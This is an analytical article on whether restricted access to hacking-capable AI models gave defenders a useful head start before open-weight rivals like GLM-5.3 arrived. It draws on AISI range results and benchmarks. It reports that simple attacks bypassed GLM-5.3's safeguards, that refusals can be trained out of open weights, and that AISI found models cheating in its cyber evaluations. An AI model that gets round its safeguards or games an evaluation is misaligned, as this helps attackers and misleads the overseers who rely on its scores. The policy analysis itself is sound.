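GPT-5.5 was the first comparable rival. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the two models similarly capable, and that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated company network. On the hardest set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. This small lead means little, because AISI had scored Mythos Preview at 73% on expert puzzles earlier that month. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering puzzle that might take a human expert 12 hours.

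By early May, GPT-5.5 was publicly available, though only users approved by OpenAI could get it to write exploits. Glasswing's partners therefore had a model this capable to themselves for only a few weeks. They kept an advantage in what they were allowed to do for much longer, because their version of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of public models.

Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, on 9 June. A week earlier, it had said it still lacked the safeguards for such a release, but it seems to have been close to finishing them. Apart from the interruption in June, the public has been able to use Fable 5 or a successor ever since, but with filters that block exploit work and some harmless debugging.

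By autumn, selected defenders sometimes got a new model only days before everyone else. Google promises members of its Fairwind Program early access, but it released Gemini 4 Carbon to the public 13 days after announcing it for selected defenders.

### The first open-weight model to come near

Open-weight models matter most to this timeline because their developers cannot take them back. AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor or ban users or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often train away its refusals.

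Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was far worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, released later by the Chinese company Moonshot, also trailed the leading closed American models.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave the model to trusted partners in the meantime, so even an open-weight developer gave selected partners a very short head start.

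GLM-5.3's weights seem to have come out on or soon after the planned date. On 17 September CAISI published an assessment that called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but the exact rate matters little when attackers can retrain the model themselves.

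How close GLM-5.3 came depends on the benchmark. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports a CyberGym score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos Preview had scored 83% in April. CyberGym tests only whether models can reproduce known flaws, and it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

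ExploitBench measures how well a model turns flaws into attacks, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, the April model, so GLM-5.3 may be closer to Mythos Preview than to Mythos 5. Even so, GLM-5.3 probably matched Mythos Preview at reproducing flaws but not at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 was still a large improvement for an attacker who previously had only GLM-5.2.

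### Was Kimi K3.1 Pro the real end of the head start?

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is another candidate for the first open-weight model near Mythos Preview's level. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, seven to ten weeks after GLM-5.3's. The model steadily improved at finding and exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both for the public version.

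*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's test. The model gets a short hint and the source code and binary of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel. It must make the program run code of the model's choosing, with the usual defences switched on. A version trained on the full data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts. The released version, trained without some of that data, succeeded on 81.0%, so removing the data doubled the failure rate. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

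The 81% can't be compared with Mythos Preview's results. Moonshot's test is internal, Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have a score on it, and a model given a hint about a disclosed flaw doesn't have to find one itself. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. In late October those included Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3.1 Pro could trail them and still be about as good as Mythos Preview.

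The removal may also be reversible. In October AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight biology models worked, but that further training might undo its effect. If the same is true of hacking, someone with the weights and a collection of exploits could restore part of what Moonshot removed.

GLM-5.3 is a better candidate than K3.1 Pro for the model that ended the head start, because it came out earlier and there are public benchmark scores for both it and Anthropic's models. K3.1 Pro may well be the stronger model for attackers, however.

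### Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. GLM-5.3 arrived about three months after the prediction, or three and a half at most.

But the prediction was about many companies, so one early release doesn't refute it. By the start of December, OpenAI, Google, Z.ai and perhaps Moonshot had such models. If four companies count as many, Anthropic was right about the number, and its predicted date was slightly too late. For a defender, though, the first company to release such a model with weak safeguards matters more than the fourth. Alex Stamos's April estimate of about six months, for downloadable models that match the best closed ones at finding bugs, was much closer.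 A Glasswing partner that used the June forecast as its deadline would have counted on at least three months it didn't have.

### The UK's ranges from April to December

AISI's simulated networks are the best common measure of progress because AISI tests models from different companies and doesn't sell any of them. Each network tests a model on a whole attack, from the first foothold to control of the target.

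| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
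| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for GPT-5.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By then, Glasswing's members may have had a better model than the one Anthropic announced, if Anthropic gave them the newer version.

Zero Energy is far more realistic than the April ranges. It took five months to design, build and secure, and follows many recommended security practices. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50. AISI's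 chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply have asked GPT-6.2 Astra to do the same. AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so every score in the table warrants some caution.

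AISI does not seem to have published a result for Mythos Preview on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI described as competitive with Mythos Preview at writing exploits, failed every time, so Mythos Preview would probably have failed too. If so, the best models went from sometimes taking over a small, weak network to reliably taking over a well-secured one in under eight months. AISI said the result supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical". OpenAI gives a model that rating if it can, without human help, build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

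Rapid progress in AI hacking ability makes a head start of a few months more valuable but leaves less time to use it. AISI measures this progress by how long a human would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a partner whose model is six months ahead of an attacker's can give it tasks about 2.4 times as long.

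In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight counterpart to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September, would appear between January and April 2027. The approved users of GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, would then have had a head start of two to five months. This estimate is rough, since AISI warned that open-weight models may not repeat the sudden improvement that closed models made in April.

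### From an invited list to three tiers

On 6 October, one week after its report on GLM-5.3, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers. Security teams can apply for whichever tier suits their work. Anthropic moved Glasswing's existing members into the Specialized Access tier.

Every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so the tiers presumably differ in what users may do with the models and how many requests the safeguards block. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, five weeks before the new tiers opened. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, together with the public Fable 5.2. The October terms cover "new models moving forward", which should include Mythos 5.2.

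Other defenders can now apply for any model that Glasswing's members have. A maker of hospital software that Anthropic had never considered inviting can ask for Mythos 5.1 and explain why it needs it. GLM-5.3 probably made the decision to accept applications easier, because keeping Mythos 5.1 from a legitimate security team does less to protect anyone once criminals can download a similar model. But Anthropic had been planning the programme since April, and said in June that it would use the programme to offer Mythos-class models to many more organisations, so it may have made the change anyway.

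The change also brought Anthropic closer to OpenAI, which had argued for open applications since April but was itself becoming more selective.

### More patches, but no sign of faster installation

Software makers fixed far more flaws after April. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in October (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Some of the increase must be due to restricted models, as Firefox's April release shows, but public models and ordinary researchers were also finding more bugs.

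These figures count fixes and don't measure speed. There seems to be no public measurement of whether hospitals, councils and companies install updates any faster now than they did in April. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported still had no known patch in November. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Many organisations that only install other people's patches would still find it very hard to test and install one within hours.

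### Attacks rose after September

The feared wave of attacks did not come during the summer. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. In early November, experts still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of vulnerabilities that vendors were discovering.

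Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software designed for authorised security tests with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements are compatible, because an attacker can use AI to try stolen passwords or look for badly configured machines without exploiting a newly discovered flaw. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses under attack were new.

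The rise began around the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. This is only weak evidence that restrictions had been holding attackers back, because attackers already had cheap open models before September, and some were also getting around the limits on closed models through illegal resellers.

### Did the delay help?

The argument that the delay worked rests on the flaws that partners fixed in browsers and operating systems before September, which GLM-5.3 could no longer find in up-to-date copies. The quiet summer is also what one would expect if the delay worked, but it would have been just as quiet if criminals simply needed time to learn the new tools.

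Critics can reply that the delay mostly postponed the preparation everyone else needed. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, and other defenders had few ways to practise with a model that strong until attackers could use one too. The Lawfare article makes this objection in its comparison to "zero Covid". Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders still can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a hospital's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems could harm patients. Learning to use such agents safely takes time, and defenders outside the programmes started late. Moonshot made a related argument for publishing its weights, saying that open models help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review.

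The makers of widely used software probably gained a lot from those five months, since they had both the model and the staff to act on its findings. For most other organisations, access to the model made less difference than either side suggests. When the AI Security Institute published its results for Mythos Preview in April, it was already advising organisations to install updates regularly, control who can log in and keep good logs, none of which requires a restricted model. In November NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed British organisations' exposure on "tech on the cheap" and called for urgent investment. A town council running old, unsupported software in April would have needed money to replace it even if Anthropic had given it Mythos Preview on the first day.
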